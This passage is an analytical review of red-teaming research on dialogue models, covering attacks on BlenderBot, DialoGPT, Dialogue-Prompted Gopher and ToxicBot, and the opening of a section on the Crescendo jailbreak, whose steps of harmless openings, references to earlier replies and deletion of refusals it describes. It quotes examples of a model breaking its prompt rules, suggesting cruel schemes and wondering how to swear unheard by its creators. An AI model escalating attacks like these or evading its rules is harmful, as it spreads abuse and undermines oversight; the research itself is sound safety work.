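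More toxic messages generally succeeded more often, but the subject mattered too. Threats had a higher success rate than insults on all three chatbots, although they were less toxic on average. Yu and Sagae then trained a model to write a message that would lead to a given unsafe reply. By adjusting how it chose words, they lowered the average toxicity of its messages from 0.44 to 0.37 and raised their success rate from 63% to 72%, though the messages became less fluent. The way each automated attack found its messages helps explain why their results differ. Mehrabi and colleagues chose among candidates by toxicity, without first trying them on the target, and the most toxic ones worked best. Yu and Sagae trained their attacker on the target's replies, so it could find messages that worked without being as openly offensive.

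A defence against the attack on DialoGPT also suggests that the toxic replies came mainly from the attacker's message, not the earlier conversation. When a reply was toxic, Mehrabi and colleagues identified the word in that message that contributed most to the toxicity, hid it and generated a new reply, leaving the earlier conversation unchanged. According to the classifier that guided the defence, this removed every toxic reply, and hiding one word was nearly always enough. The improvement was smaller on other classifiers, and some of the new replies might have been harmless even with no word hidden. Still, changing one word of the last message should not have helped so much if the earlier exchanges had been causing the toxic replies.

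None of these experiments provides much evidence about gradual escalation. Yu and Sagae drew the histories for the trained and untrained attackers from the same source and changed how the attacker wrote the last message, so the rise in unsafe replies from 9% to 26% is an effect of the message. They did not test the same message after different histories, and the single-message tests on the crowdworkers' attacks show only what happens without any history.

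Even a full comparison would show only whether a prepared message works better in the middle of a conversation. In gradual escalation, the attacker also shapes the earlier exchanges. The earlier messages came from a dataset in the attack on BlenderBot and were ordinary chat in the attack on DialoGPT. Neither attacker could steer the conversation towards a point where the last message would work better.

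## Prompted Gopher attacked over whole dialogues by another language model

In February 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had a language model play the user in whole conversations with Dialogue-Prompted Gopher (DPG). The attacking model, which they call the red LM, read each reply before it wrote the next message. It was also Gopher, but with different prompts.

This removes one uncertainty about the attacks on BlenderBot, where crowdworkers did better late in a conversation, perhaps because they were working out the bot's weaknesses. In the dialogue experiments, the red LM had no reward for success and no memory from one dialogue to the next, but it did read DPG's replies and could react to them.

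### What a single question achieved

The researchers first attacked DPG with single opening questions. They gave the red LM the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and had it continue until they had half a million different questions. DPG answered each one in a new conversation, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

The researchers then used these results to get harder questions. In one method, they showed the red LM five of its earlier questions, favouring those that had worked, and let it write more. In another, they fine-tuned it on the questions that had worked. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the red LM more highly the more offensive the classifier found DPG's answer. A penalty kept the red LM close to its starting point, and weakening the penalty produced questions that worked more often but resembled each other more. For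 comparison, the researchers sent DPG the opening questions that crowdworkers had written for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Each reply counts as one attempt:

| Who wrote the question | Offensive questions | Offensive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Red LM, untrained | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Red LM, shown earlier questions | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Red LM, fine-tuned on successes | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Red LM, reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.5% | 13.9% |
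| Red LM, reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 19.5% | 27.7% |
| Red LM, reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 18.9% | 42.3% |
| Crowdworkers | 35.6% | 11.7% |

With the weak penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the red LM kept asking what DPG would do if it were invisible. DPG's answers weren't necessarily vicious. When DPG replied to questions from the untrained red LM, the classifier flagged 46% of the replies that mentioned invisibility. One reply that mentioned invisibility said only that it was useful for spying on people.

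Offensive questions were more likely to draw offensive replies, as with BlenderBot. For the red LM that was given earlier questions, the published breakdown implies that DPG replied offensively to 35% of the offensive questions and 5.6% of the others. But reinforcement learning also found inoffensive questions that drew offensive replies. With the weak penalty, DPG must have replied offensively to at least 29% of the inoffensive questions, even if every offensive question drew an offensive reply.

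A red LM with only seven billion parameters did about as well without training, at 4.3%, and reached 13.4% when it was given earlier questions. Single questions also led DPG to repeat passages from its training data in 1,709 of the half-million replies. When the red LM generated questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and some were real numbers that DPG gave as its own.

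A well-chosen question could get an offensive reply more than ten times as often as an ordinary one, with no conversation before it. A high rate of offensive replies late in a dialogue would therefore not by itself show that the attack depended on the earlier turns.

### Four ways to play the user

In the dialogue experiments, the red LM and DPG took turns for up to 16 messages, or eight exchanges, with the red LM writing first. Perez and colleagues generated 4,000 dialogues with each of four methods:

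- The zero-shot method gave the red LM a prompt about a user who tries to provoke Gopher into toxic replies, subtly and without being too toxic in turn.
- The conditional zero-shot method used the same prompt, but took the first message from the untrained opening questions.
- The few-shot method added two example conversations to the prompt. The researchers drew them at random from 85 conversations in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue in which the bot had given at least seven offensive replies. A full conversation there has seven bot replies, so in most of these examples the bot had presumably offended every time.
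- The non-adversarial control gave the red LM the same prompt as DPG, so that it wrote the messages of the ordinary user who appears there.

DPG was set up the same way in all four methods and received only the attacker's messages, not the attacker's instructions. Any difference between the methods therefore came from those messages, including their effect on DPG's later replies.

Unlike BlenderBot, DPG could also usually use the whole dialogue as context. According to Rae and colleagues, its prompt took up about 800 of the 2,048 tokens in its window, which left about 78 tokens for each of 16 messages.

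None of these methods involved training, and the researchers did not apply reinforcement learning to dialogues, so the red LM was not trained to plan a conversation towards an offensive reply. It continued the conversation as a provocative user might. Three years later, Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM (2025) studied simple automatic attackers of this general kind, and the risk to business dialogue systems, in *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*.

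### More offensive replies later in the dialogue

With all three adversarial methods, DPG's replies tended to become offensive more often as the dialogue went on. Perez and colleagues do not report such a trend for the control. The conditional zero-shot dialogues opened with the same kind of question as the earlier experiment, so about 3.7% of their first replies should have been offensive. With 4,000 dialogues, a rate of around 5% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so even a two-point rise would be unlikely to be due to chance.

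The researchers measured the rate at each point in the dialogue. Unlike a conversation-level success rate, this rate does not rise just because there are more replies.

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" concluded that some harmful behaviour doesn't occur in the first exchange and requires a multi-turn attack to find. The evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody sent DPG the late messages on their own, and some of them might have worked just as well as opening messages. The trained red LM had drawn offensive replies from DPG with 42% of its single questions.

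### One offensive reply after another

The second finding was that "offensive replies beget offensive replies". For all methods, DPG was more likely to reply offensively when more of the preceding messages were offensive.

If these messages included the red LM's, the finding would partly repeat that offensive messages draw offensive replies. The paper counts back over one to seven previous "utterances", a word it uses elsewhere for both speakers' messages. But in a dialogue with eight messages per speaker, DPG's last reply follows seven of its own replies and 15 messages in all. The limit of seven and the wording of the finding both suggest that the researchers counted only DPG's replies, though they never say so outright.

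Even then, the pattern doesn't show that one offensive reply caused the next. Suppose replies have no effect on each other, but each has a 2% chance of being offensive in 90% of dialogues and a 50% chance in the other 10%, perhaps because of the topic.

1. Over all dialogues, the share of offensive replies is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%.
2. The bad dialogues contribute 5 of these 6.8 percentage points, so an offensive reply has a 74% chance of coming from a bad dialogue.
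3. The reply after an offensive one is therefore offensive with a probability of 0.74 × 50% + 0.26 × 2%, or about 37%.

After two offensive replies in a row, the figure is 49%, and after seven it is 50%. The earlier replies only show which kind of dialogue it is and don't make the chatbot more hostile, although the pattern can look that way.

With a smoother spread of rates, the climb is more gradual and can match real self-reinforcement exactly. Pólya's urn is an example of such self-reinforcement. The urn starts with one black ball and nine white ones. Each reply corresponds to drawing a ball, with black meaning offensive, and returning it with another of the same colour. Each offensive reply therefore makes the next more likely. The chance starts at 10%, rises to 18% after one offensive reply and reaches 47% after seven in a row. Yet a suitable mixture of dialogues, each with its own constant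 rate, gives every possible sequence of offensive and inoffensive replies the same probability as the urn does. In such a case, a record of which replies were offensive could not distinguish the two explanations, however many dialogues it covered.

The measurement may also exaggerate the effect. A reply that follows seven offensive ones must be the eighth and last, while a reply that follows one can come anywhere from the second onwards. Since DPG's replies got worse over the dialogue, longer runs of offensive replies would be followed by a somewhat higher rate of them even if one offensive reply did not make the next more likely.

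The classifier is another possible source of error. It was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, fine-tuned on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, and it took the conversation history as input along with the reply. It classified 84.5% of held-out messages from that dataset correctly. But it had learned to associate odd-numbered messages with offensiveness, because people wrote all of those messages in the training data, and their messages were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the bots'. The classifier therefore flagged the red LM's questions far too often, until the researchers put "Hello" in front of them to shift their position. It could also have learned that offensive replies tend to come late in a conversation or after other offensive replies, since the training data contained the first pattern and probably the second. The paper describes a correction only for the difference between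 odd and even positions.

A direct test would be to take dialogues in which DPG had replied offensively, replace those replies with harmless ones, leave the user's messages unchanged and sample the next reply many times. If offensive replies make further offensive replies more likely, the replacement should lower the rate of offensive replies.

### Why the average rose

The mixture of good and bad dialogues can explain why offensive replies cluster, but not why they became more common. In this mixture, each dialogue keeps its own rate of offensive replies throughout, so the average stays at 6.8% from the first exchange to the eighth. For the average to rise, either the rates must change during dialogues or some dialogues must drop out.

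The researchers ended a dialogue early when the red LM produced two line breaks in a row, which happened in 25% of cases. If all of these were good dialogues in the example, 65 good ones and 10 bad ones out of every 100 dialogues would reach the last exchange, and the average there would be 8.4% instead of 6.8%. If rates within dialogues stay constant and a quarter of dialogues end early, the average can rise by at most a third, to 9.1% here, even if the missing dialogues would have had no offensive replies. Early endings could just as well lower the average, since a quarrel might also make a conversation end sooner. If the rise was larger than a third, something within the dialogues must have changed, unless one method lost many more dialogues than the others.

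The red LM might have sent more offensive messages as the dialogues went on. In the single-question experiment, 35% of offensive questions and 5.6% of the others drew offensive replies. If those rates applied throughout a dialogue and the share of the red LM's messages that were offensive grew from 7% to 30%, the share of offensive replies would rise from about 7.7% to 14.5%. The dialogue results cover only DPG's replies, so they don't show whether this happened.

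It is plausible, however, because the red LM was Gopher without the polite prompt. Rae and colleagues found that, without that prompt, larger versions of Gopher continued toxic text more toxically than small ones. An offensive reply from DPG could therefore have made the red LM's next message harsher, and that message could have made DPG's next reply worse. The conversation would then matter partly because of its effect on the attacker. A human attacker who stayed calm, or a script of fixed messages, might not produce the same rise.

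A third possibility is that the dialogue history affected DPG directly. As hostile messages accumulated, DPG's polite prompt made up a smaller share of the text it was continuing. Since language models tend to copy their context, this could make later replies worse even if the user's messages got no harsher.

### An angry email and an easy test

One dialogue in the appendix to Perez and colleagues looks a lot like a later jailbreak. The user is furious with someone, and DPG asks how angry. When the user says they are angry enough to scream, DPG offers to help write an angry email. The user accepts, and DPG suggests adding some swear words. The user agrees and asks for something hurtful too, then wants the email to make the person feel very bad, then stupid. In the eighth message, the user considers adding a threat or an insult. DPG agrees along the way, sometimes with a reply as short as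 "OK".

DPG produced both the email and the swear words, and the red LM built on them. Crescendo, the gradual attack on refusal-trained assistants, deliberately uses the model's own answers in much the same way, whereas the red LM's prompt only asked it to be subtle.

The resemblance is limited, partly because DPG never resisted, so the dialogue doesn't show that the slow approach was necessary. DPG might have agreed to write a threatening email if the user had asked for one at the start. It also never wrote the email. The classifier judged its later replies offensive even though they did little more than agree, whereas someone attacking a modern assistant would usually want the finished text.

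In another dialogue, the classifier judged most of DPG's replies offensive but none of the red LM's messages. The user says a test was so easy that it hardly took any studying, and DPG calls the user dumb. The user objects mildly and tries to discuss the purpose of grades. DPG predicts a low grade, says the user can't think, and threatens to report the user to the dean. DPG agrees and drops the threat only after the user calls this a bit harsh.

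The user stayed civil in this dialogue, so a harsher attacker can't explain DPG's insults. But DPG was insulting from its first reply, so a dialogue like this wouldn't make the average rise either. It could be one of the bad dialogues in the mixture, or DPG's first reply could have established a hostile character that DPG then kept up.

In a third dialogue, the user turns down a party invitation and DPG responds politely. The user then asks why DPG is so rude on "this forum", and DPG starts swearing and stays hostile to the end, even while the user advises that so much anger is unhealthy. DPG had not been rude before, so it seems to have adopted the role that the accusation implied. A dialogue like this doesn't fit a constant rate of offensive replies, which suggests that something in the conversation can change DPG's behaviour. However, the researchers chose these dialogues as illustrations,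 so the examples provide little evidence of how often each pattern occurred.

### Rules that DPG named and then broke

DPG had no refusal training, but its prompt contained something like rules. The prompt begins by describing Gopher as respectful, polite and inclusive, then gives a sample conversation of 13 exchanges. When the user asks whether Joe Biden is a better president than his predecessor, Gopher says that its training keeps it from having opinions on political, social or religious issues, and offers to talk about something else. When the user mentions a tingling leg, Gopher recommends seeing a doctor. Most of the other exchanges are ordinary questions about topics like history, physics and how Gopher works. The user never insults Gopher or asks it to help hurt someone.

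The remark about training was part of the script. Nobody had trained Gopher to avoid these subjects.

The prompt did have some effect. When Rae and colleagues tested prompted models with 2,000 questions, larger models' replies were no more toxic than smaller models', and mostly slightly less so. Unprompted models, by contrast, became more toxic with size when they continued toxic sentences. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at following the prompt's request for politeness.

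But DPG sometimes named a rule and then broke it. Asked about sex, it wrote in brackets that it was ignoring the request not to discuss political, social and religious issues, then answered. In another reply, it wrote that its creators had told it to avoid opinions on such subjects, then criticised Elon Musk's ethics and insulted him. In a third, it wrote that it wanted to swear at the user, that its creators had presumably programmed it not to, and that it wondered how to do so without them hearing.

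All of these were replies to single questions from the untrained red LM, so they needed no build-up over earlier turns. They also show that a rule in a prompt works very differently from a trained refusal. The prompt makes DPG more likely to mention the rule, but a character who mentions a rule and then breaks it is also a believable continuation, particularly in a joke. Refusal training makes the refusal itself more likely when the request is harmful.

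Rae and colleagues also print two conversations between one of them and DPG, both of which begin with the user asking how to make someone's life hell. In one, DPG called the question horrible, and when the user insisted on wanting to hurt someone, it recommended getting help. In the other, DPG replied that this sounded unkind and asked whether the user was sure. The user said it was fine just this once, and DPG suggested two cruel schemes, the second of which ended in killing the person.

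This comes closer to a jailbreak than the angry email, because DPG first objected and then gave way. But it is only one pair of conversations, and they differed before the user applied any pressure. DPG samples its replies at random, so it answered the same question with a firm objection in one conversation and a weak one in the other. The user's reassurance may have mattered, but nobody tried it after the firmer reply.

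### Adding refusals and ending dialogues early

Perez and colleagues noticed that DPG often accepted the premise of a bad question, for example by describing what it would steal if it could get away with it. They recommended adding examples of a speaker rejecting the other's premise or refusing to answer, either to the training data or to the prompt. In a summary for DeepMind's website, they also suggested training the model to make its original harmful replies less likely, blocking phrases that often occur in those replies, and removing offensive passages from the training data, where one joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times.

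Supervised refusal training applies the first of these suggestions on a large scale. Adding a few examples to the prompt is much easier, but DPG named a rule and broke it in some replies, which suggests that such examples are unreliable.

The researchers also advised stopping offensive dialogues as soon as possible. This would reduce offensive replies whether or not each one causes the next. In the mixture of good and bad dialogues, a dialogue of eight exchanges contains an average of 0.54 offensive replies. If a perfect classifier ended every dialogue at the first offensive reply, the average would fall to 0.23. However, 57% of the dialogues it ended would be good ones that had produced an offensive reply by chance.

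Deleting the offensive reply from the history would be less disruptive than ending the dialogue. In the mixture, however, it would not improve later replies, because the topic or whatever else made the dialogue bad would still be there. It would help only if the reply itself made later ones worse, which the experiment did not establish. If an attacker wants one particular answer, ending the dialogue after DPG has given it is too late, so a defence has to check the reply before the user sees it.

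## A chatbot trained to escalate conversations with DialoGPT and BlenderBot

The red LM that talked with DPG was instructed to provoke but was not trained to build up a conversation. In 2023, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small chatbot, ToxicBot (called ToxicChat in one version of the preprint), to make its messages more toxic as a conversation goes on. Its intended method is closer to gradual escalation than those of the earlier attacks on open-domain chatbots, but the evidence that escalation made it work is much weaker than the paper suggests.

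### Messages that had failed on their own

ToxicBot grew out of a single-message attack. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless-looking messages that draw toxic replies. They sent a million posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan to the smallest BlenderBot and to TwitterBot, a similar chatbot fine-tuned on Twitter. They used Perspective API to find non-toxic posts that drew toxic replies, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write more like them. Many of the effective posts were questions, often about race, gender or politics.

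The researchers then tried the new messages on chatbots not used in the training. The best version of the attack drew toxic replies to non-toxic messages in 4.0% of attempts on the medium-sized BlenderBot, 10.6% on the largest BlenderBot and 10.7% on DialoGPT, with each reply counted as one attempt.

For their pilot, Chen and colleagues collected messages from this attack that had failed to get a toxic reply. They made three sets of ten, built 50 sequences by picking five messages at random, and sent each sequence as one conversation to DialoGPT and two sizes of BlenderBot. Some of these conversations contained a toxic reply. They didn't report how many, so readers can't compare the result with what the same number of separate tries would have produced.

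It does give one example in detail, the DialoGPT conversation about "this guy". These are the Perspective API scores of all the replies:

| Message | Reply within the conversation | Reply to the message alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.666 | 0.341 |

Si and colleagues also print these five messages as examples of their single-message attack. Three of them, including the fifth, had drawn offensive replies from the same medium-sized DialoGPT without any earlier conversation, so the steady climb in the middle column may not be escalation, although it looks like it.

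Si and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the few most probable continuations at each step and outputs the best one at the end, so a message always gets the same reply. Chen and colleagues instead sampled one reply at random for each message. The earlier results suggest that at least three of the messages weren't as harmless as those samples made them look.

Chen and colleagues concluded from the pilot that messages in rising order of toxicity work better than messages in random order, although the sequences they describe were all random. Their main evidence is that, in conversations that turned toxic, replies scored higher for toxicity than the messages they answered, by an average of 0.5 for BlenderBot. That average must include the toxic reply, since the earlier replies all scored below 0.5 and could hardly have exceeded their messages by that much. A conversation in which a non-toxic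 message gets a toxic reply will show such a gap whether or not it escalated. The change in toxicity from one exchange to the next is a better measure of escalation, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it differed little between the conversations that turned toxic and the others.

### Training the attacker

ToxicBot is the medium-sized DialoGPT, fine-tuned on 1,000 artificial conversations of ten sentences each. The sentences came from a public collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of arranging them, which produced four attackers:

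- The rising attacker learned from conversations with one comment from each tenth of the toxicity scale, mildest first.
- The split attacker learned from non-toxic messages paired with toxic replies, with both becoming more toxic over the conversation.
- The random attacker learned from comments picked and ordered at random.
- The mild attacker learned only from non-toxic comments, also in rising order.

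The comments in a training conversation were unrelated to each other, so fine-tuning could teach ToxicBot to make each message harsher than the last, but not to steer a conversation from a harmless subject to a harmful one. ToxicBot also received no reward for success, unlike the attacker that Yu and Sagae trained on BlenderBot's replies. Chen and colleagues list this lack of feedback as a limitation.

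In each attack, the researchers supplied the opening sentence and ToxicBot wrote the other four messages, generating each one from the dialogue history. To find good openings, they first ran 500 conversations between ToxicBot and DialoGPT that began with random Reddit comments. They kept the 205 openings whose conversations produced a toxic reply.

### Rising order or harsher messages

Each attacker held 100 conversations with the medium-sized DialoGPT, using these selected openings. Each conversation is one attempt and succeeds if at least one of the five replies is toxic. The last column counts only conversations in which a toxic reply followed a non-toxic message.

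| Attacker | Average toxicity of its messages | Any toxic reply | Toxic reply to a non-toxic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.087 | 10% | 7% |
| Mild | 0.356 | 12% | 8% |
| Split | 0.186 | 37% | 13% |
| Rising | 0.355 | 42% | 13% |

The margin of error is about ten points for the 42% and six for the 10%. The 32-point gap between them could be off by about 11 points either way, so it isn't due to chance. The gap between 13% and 7% could well be due to chance, because a difference of six points or more would still occur about one time in six if the two attackers were equally good at this.

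The escalating attacker drew more toxic replies, but mostly by being toxic itself. In 29 of the attacker's 42 successful conversations with DialoGPT, the model was toxic only in reply to toxic messages.

This is unsurprising given the training data. Each rising conversation takes one comment from each tenth of the scale, so half its comments are toxic, and all of those come in the second half. The random attacker was trained on toxic comments only as often as they occurred in the collection, and the low average toxicity of its messages suggests that they were rare. The two attackers' training data therefore differs in both the order of the comments and their toxicity. Training another attacker on the rising conversations with their comments shuffled could have separated the two effects.

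Chen and colleagues came closest to this control in an experiment on openings, where they trained ToxicBot on randomly ordered Wikipedia comments. With the selected openings, it drew a toxic reply in 36% of conversations, and in 14% it did so after a non-toxic message. These rates are indistinguishable from the 42% and 13% for the attacker trained on comments in rising order. The comments came from a different source, so this isn't a clean test either, but it shows that an attacker can do about as well without learning from rising order.

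Tests with single messages are further evidence that toxicity matters by itself. Si and colleagues found that toxic messages from 4chan and Reddit drew toxic replies about 1.5 to 8 times as often as non-toxic ones, depending on the chatbot and the source. TwitterBot, for example, gave toxic replies to 15.3% of toxic messages from 4chan and 3.7% of non-toxic ones. If those rates held regardless of what came earlier in a conversation, five non-toxic messages would draw at least one toxic reply in 17% of conversations. If two of the five were toxic, this would rise to 36%, whatever their order.

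DialoGPT also tends to side with offensive users. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers label its replies to Reddit threads and found that it agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with safe ones. Reddit users showed the same pattern more strongly, agreeing with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones. The researchers suspect that users rarely reply to an offensive comment unless they agree with it, and DialoGPT learned from such threads.

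The table's toxicity score for the mild attacker may be wrong. It puts the mild attacker's messages level with the rising attacker's, but the mild attacker had trained only on non-toxic comments, and in tests on three other chatbots its average toxicity scores were between 0.061 and 0.076. If the table is right, toxicity alone does not explain the rising attacker's success, because the mild attacker succeeded in only 12% of conversations.

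Those tests used different openings, but the opening is only one of the five messages. Even replacing an opening that scored 0 with one that scored 1 would raise the average by 0.2, unless it also made ToxicBot's own messages much harsher. The average toxicity of the replies is also suspicious. It is nearly the same for the mild attacker (0.140) and the rising one (0.143), although one succeeded less than a third as often as the other. The mild attacker's scores may be wrong, and they are too doubtful to show that escalation helps.

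All these results depend on Perspective API. Chen and colleagues justify using it by citing Si and colleagues, who found that it agreed with human judgement 92.9% of the time. But most of the sentences in that check were harmless, which makes high agreement easy to reach. Human annotators considered only 53% of the sentences that the API flagged to be toxic, and the API flagged 64% of the sentences that the annotators considered toxic. If the same held for ToxicBot's conversations, people would consider almost half of the "toxic" replies acceptable. This affects every attacker's results, so it casts more doubt on the size of the success rates than on the gap between the attackers.

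### Attacks on other chatbots

Chen and colleagues then tested ToxicBot on three chatbots they hadn't used when choosing the openings. For comparison, they also sent messages from existing collections, which couldn't adapt to the chatbot's replies. The figures show the share of conversations with any toxic reply and, in brackets, the share with a toxic reply to a non-toxic message. "Ordinary openings" came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence fragments from the web.

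| Source of the messages | BlenderBot large | BlenderBot small | DialoGPT large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising attacker, selected openings | 34% (10%) | 67% (11%) | 65% (12%) |
| Rising attacker, ordinary openings | 33% (8%) | 60% (9%) | 41% (12%) |
| Mild attacker, ordinary openings | 1% (0%) | 9% (1%) | 5% (2%) |
| Offensive messages from Build it Break it Fix it | 24% (4%) | 76% (10%) | 3% (6%) |
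| Attack messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 10% (7%) | 15% (4%) | 17% (12%) |

The attack clearly transfers. The three figures in the top row each have a margin of about nine points, and friendly messages drew a toxic reply in at most 2% of conversations.

Whether ToxicBot improves on plain insults is less clear. The offensive messages from Build it Break it Fix it scored 76% to ToxicBot's 67% on the small BlenderBot, but 24% to its 34% on the large one. Both differences could be due to chance. ToxicBot's messages were slightly less toxic on average, which helps if the aim is to avoid detection.

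ToxicBot was far ahead only on the large DialoGPT, where the paper's figures for the offensive messages can't be right. It gives 3% for toxic replies and 6% for toxic replies to non-toxic messages, but the first figure should include the second. The 3% looks too low, because replies to the offensive messages had an average toxicity of 0.121, compared with 0.086 for replies to the messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, which reportedly succeeded in 17% of conversations.

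ToxicBot mostly did better than the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue messages. Chen and colleagues present their attack as drawing more toxic behaviour than the crowdworkers' approach, but this comparison doesn't test that claim. The workers wrote those messages for particular points in live conversations, so their performance out of context is weak evidence of how well a person would do.

ToxicBot compares even less favourably with the earlier single-message attack. On the large BlenderBot, the best messages from Si and colleagues drew toxic replies 10.6% of the time. Five of them, picked at random and sent in separate chats, would therefore draw at least one toxic reply 43% of the time. ToxicBot scored 10% on the corresponding measure, toxic replies to non-toxic messages. Chen and colleagues state that the earlier messages work less well in conversation, but their result tables don't include those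 messages.

Changes in the scoring could explain part of this gap. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that Google doesn't always announce when it retrains Perspective API. When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts was little more than half the 2020 figure. If half of the toxic replies in the single-message attack no longer counted, five tries would still succeed in 24% of cases.

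The selected openings raised the success rate on the large DialoGPT by 24 points, well outside the margin of error, but only slightly on BlenderBot. The openings had been selected in conversations with a smaller DialoGPT, so they may exploit weaknesses that the two versions share. The gain on DialoGPT suggests that the start of a conversation can matter. But the average toxicity of the messages also rose, from 0.345 to 0.459, and the opening alone could explain that rise only if it had become far more toxic. ToxicBot also reads the dialogue history, so a harsher opening may have made its later messages harsher.

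### Safety filters and smaller models

A safety filter removed most of the toxic replies. With ordinary openings, the rising attacker's success rate per conversation fell as follows:

| Target | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot large | 33% | 2% |
| BlenderBot small | 60% | 10% |
| DialoGPT large | 41% | 9% |

The filter stopped between 78% and 94% of the conversations that had succeeded without it. The abstract describes ToxicBot as bypassing this defence, which is true only of the remaining conversations.

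Chen and colleagues applied the filter to replies the chatbots had already generated. A live filter would also keep many toxic replies out of the dialogue history, so it would do better than these figures suggest if such replies make later ones worse.

The other defence was knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. ToxicBot succeeded in only 5% of conversations with the medium-sized BlenderBot, compared with 33% for the large one. Chen and colleagues still judged distillation unreliable, because the small BlenderBot did much worse than the large one. They treat both smaller models as distilled, but Si and colleagues describe only the medium-sized one that way, so the small model's failure may have nothing to do with distillation.

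### Where the 82% comes from

The paper's best-known number is 82%. According to the abstract, Chen and colleagues found individual non-toxic sentences that elicit toxic behaviour in a conversation, and existing tools consider 82% of them safe. These sentences are the 205 selected openings, of which only 37 drew a toxic reply when the researchers tested them as single messages. The 82% is the other 168, which single-message tests would miss.

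This compares five replies with one. The 205 openings came from 500 conversations, a success rate of 41%, which is exactly what the repeated-tries formula gives for five independent replies with a 10% chance each. Suppose that every reply did have a 10% chance of being toxic, whatever the message and whatever came before it. The first toxic reply would then fall as follows:

| Exchange with the first toxic reply | Expected conversations out of 500 |
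|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 36.5 |
| 5 | 32.8 |
| Any of the five | about 205 |

In about 155 of these conversations, DialoGPT's first toxic reply would come after a message that ToxicBot had written. The researchers would still collect the opening as a sentence that elicits toxicity. If they then sent each of the 205 openings alone and sampled one reply, about 20 would succeed. They would conclude that single-message tests miss 90% of dangerous openings, even though neither the opening nor the history affects toxicity in this scenario. The actual figure, 82%, is lower.

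Random sampling widens the gap even for openings that do cause trouble. The researchers gave each opening five chances and kept it if it succeeded once. An opening that draws a toxic reply 20% of the time could enter the collection this way, but a single new try would fail four times out of five. Much of the success recorded during selection is therefore luck that doesn't carry over to a new test.

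Some of the openings may have been harmful to begin with. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from Reddit comments and mention no toxicity filter at this step. In another experiment, comments from the same source had an average toxicity of 0.233, compared with about 0.05 for fragments from RealToxicityPrompts that they had filtered. The "existing tools" in the abstract are only the single-message test, so the figure doesn't mean that a toxicity classifier had cleared the openings.

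In this example, the 37 successes exceed the 20 expected by chance, so the selected openings were probably riskier than average. This would fit their success on the large DialoGPT. But it means single messages can reveal some of the risk, which is rather the opposite of what the 82% is supposed to show.

A fair test with and without the history would have to use the message just before the toxic reply, not the opening.

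### Toxic replies to non-toxic messages

The best remaining evidence for an effect of the conversation comes from comparing the rising and mild attackers on the three other chatbots. When both used ordinary openings, the rising attacker drew a toxic reply to a non-toxic message in 29 of 300 conversations, and the mild attacker in 3 of 300. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference.

Gradual escalation was not necessarily responsible. A message counts as non-toxic up to a score of 0.5, and the mild attacker's messages mostly scored far below that. Some of the rising attacker's "non-toxic" messages may have scored just under the threshold and been unpleasant enough to draw a toxic reply without any history. Others may have followed an openly toxic message that was still affecting the chatbot. In that case the dialogue history would matter, but a sudden insult might work just as well as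 a slow build-up.

The mild attacker was also trained on comments in order of rising toxicity, but it succeeded in only 1% to 9% of conversations, even when every toxic reply counted. Escalating within the non-toxic range therefore achieved very little. This is only weak evidence against escalation in general, because messages with an average toxicity of about 0.07 can't have escalated very far.

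Replaying ToxicBot's recorded messages to BlenderBot in a different order would have helped settle the matter. Chen and colleagues used beam search for BlenderBot, so one replay of each conversation would have been enough. The shuffled messages would have fitted BlenderBot's replies less well, but they would have been exactly as toxic and allowed the same number of tries.

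## Gradual escalation against refusal-trained assistants

ToxicBot got most of its toxic replies by sending toxic messages. This works poorly against assistants trained to refuse openly harmful requests. In Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft first published in April 2024, the user's messages stay harmless in wording, and the harmful material comes from the assistant's replies.

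### How Crescendo works

The attacker opens with a general, often historical, question about a subject near the goal. The answer usually mentions something a little closer to the goal, and the attacker asks for more about that. After a few steps, a reply contains what the assistant would have refused to write if asked directly. The attacker's later messages refer to earlier replies with words like "it" or "the second one", so they rarely have to name anything harmful. The attacker can then keep adjusting the text, for example by asking for a version aimed at the residents of one town.

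Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. DPG's conversation about an angry email had escalated in much the same way, but without a plan or any refusals to overcome.

The harmless-looking messages that Si and colleagues sent to BlenderBot are also an early counterpart to harmless openings. Each of those messages had to produce the bad reply by itself, whereas Crescendo's opening question only has to get an ordinary answer that the attacker can build on.

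Crescendomation, the automated version of the attack, can revise and resend refused messages up to ten times per conversation, much as the researchers had done by hand. It deletes the refused question from the history that the target reads, so the target writes its next reply from a history without any refusals. It keeps the question in the attacker's own notes, marked as refused.

The workers who attacked BlenderBot could not delete refusals, because its canned replies stayed in the conversation. Deleting refusals probably helps an attack, since a refusal in the history should make another more likely if the model tends to continue in the manner of its earlier replies. When Russinovich and colleagues turned off deletion for GPT-4, one task on political misinformation still succeeded every time, but a hate-speech task became hard. Allowing twenty exchanges instead of ten made up for only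 part of the loss.

### What the earlier exchanges contribute

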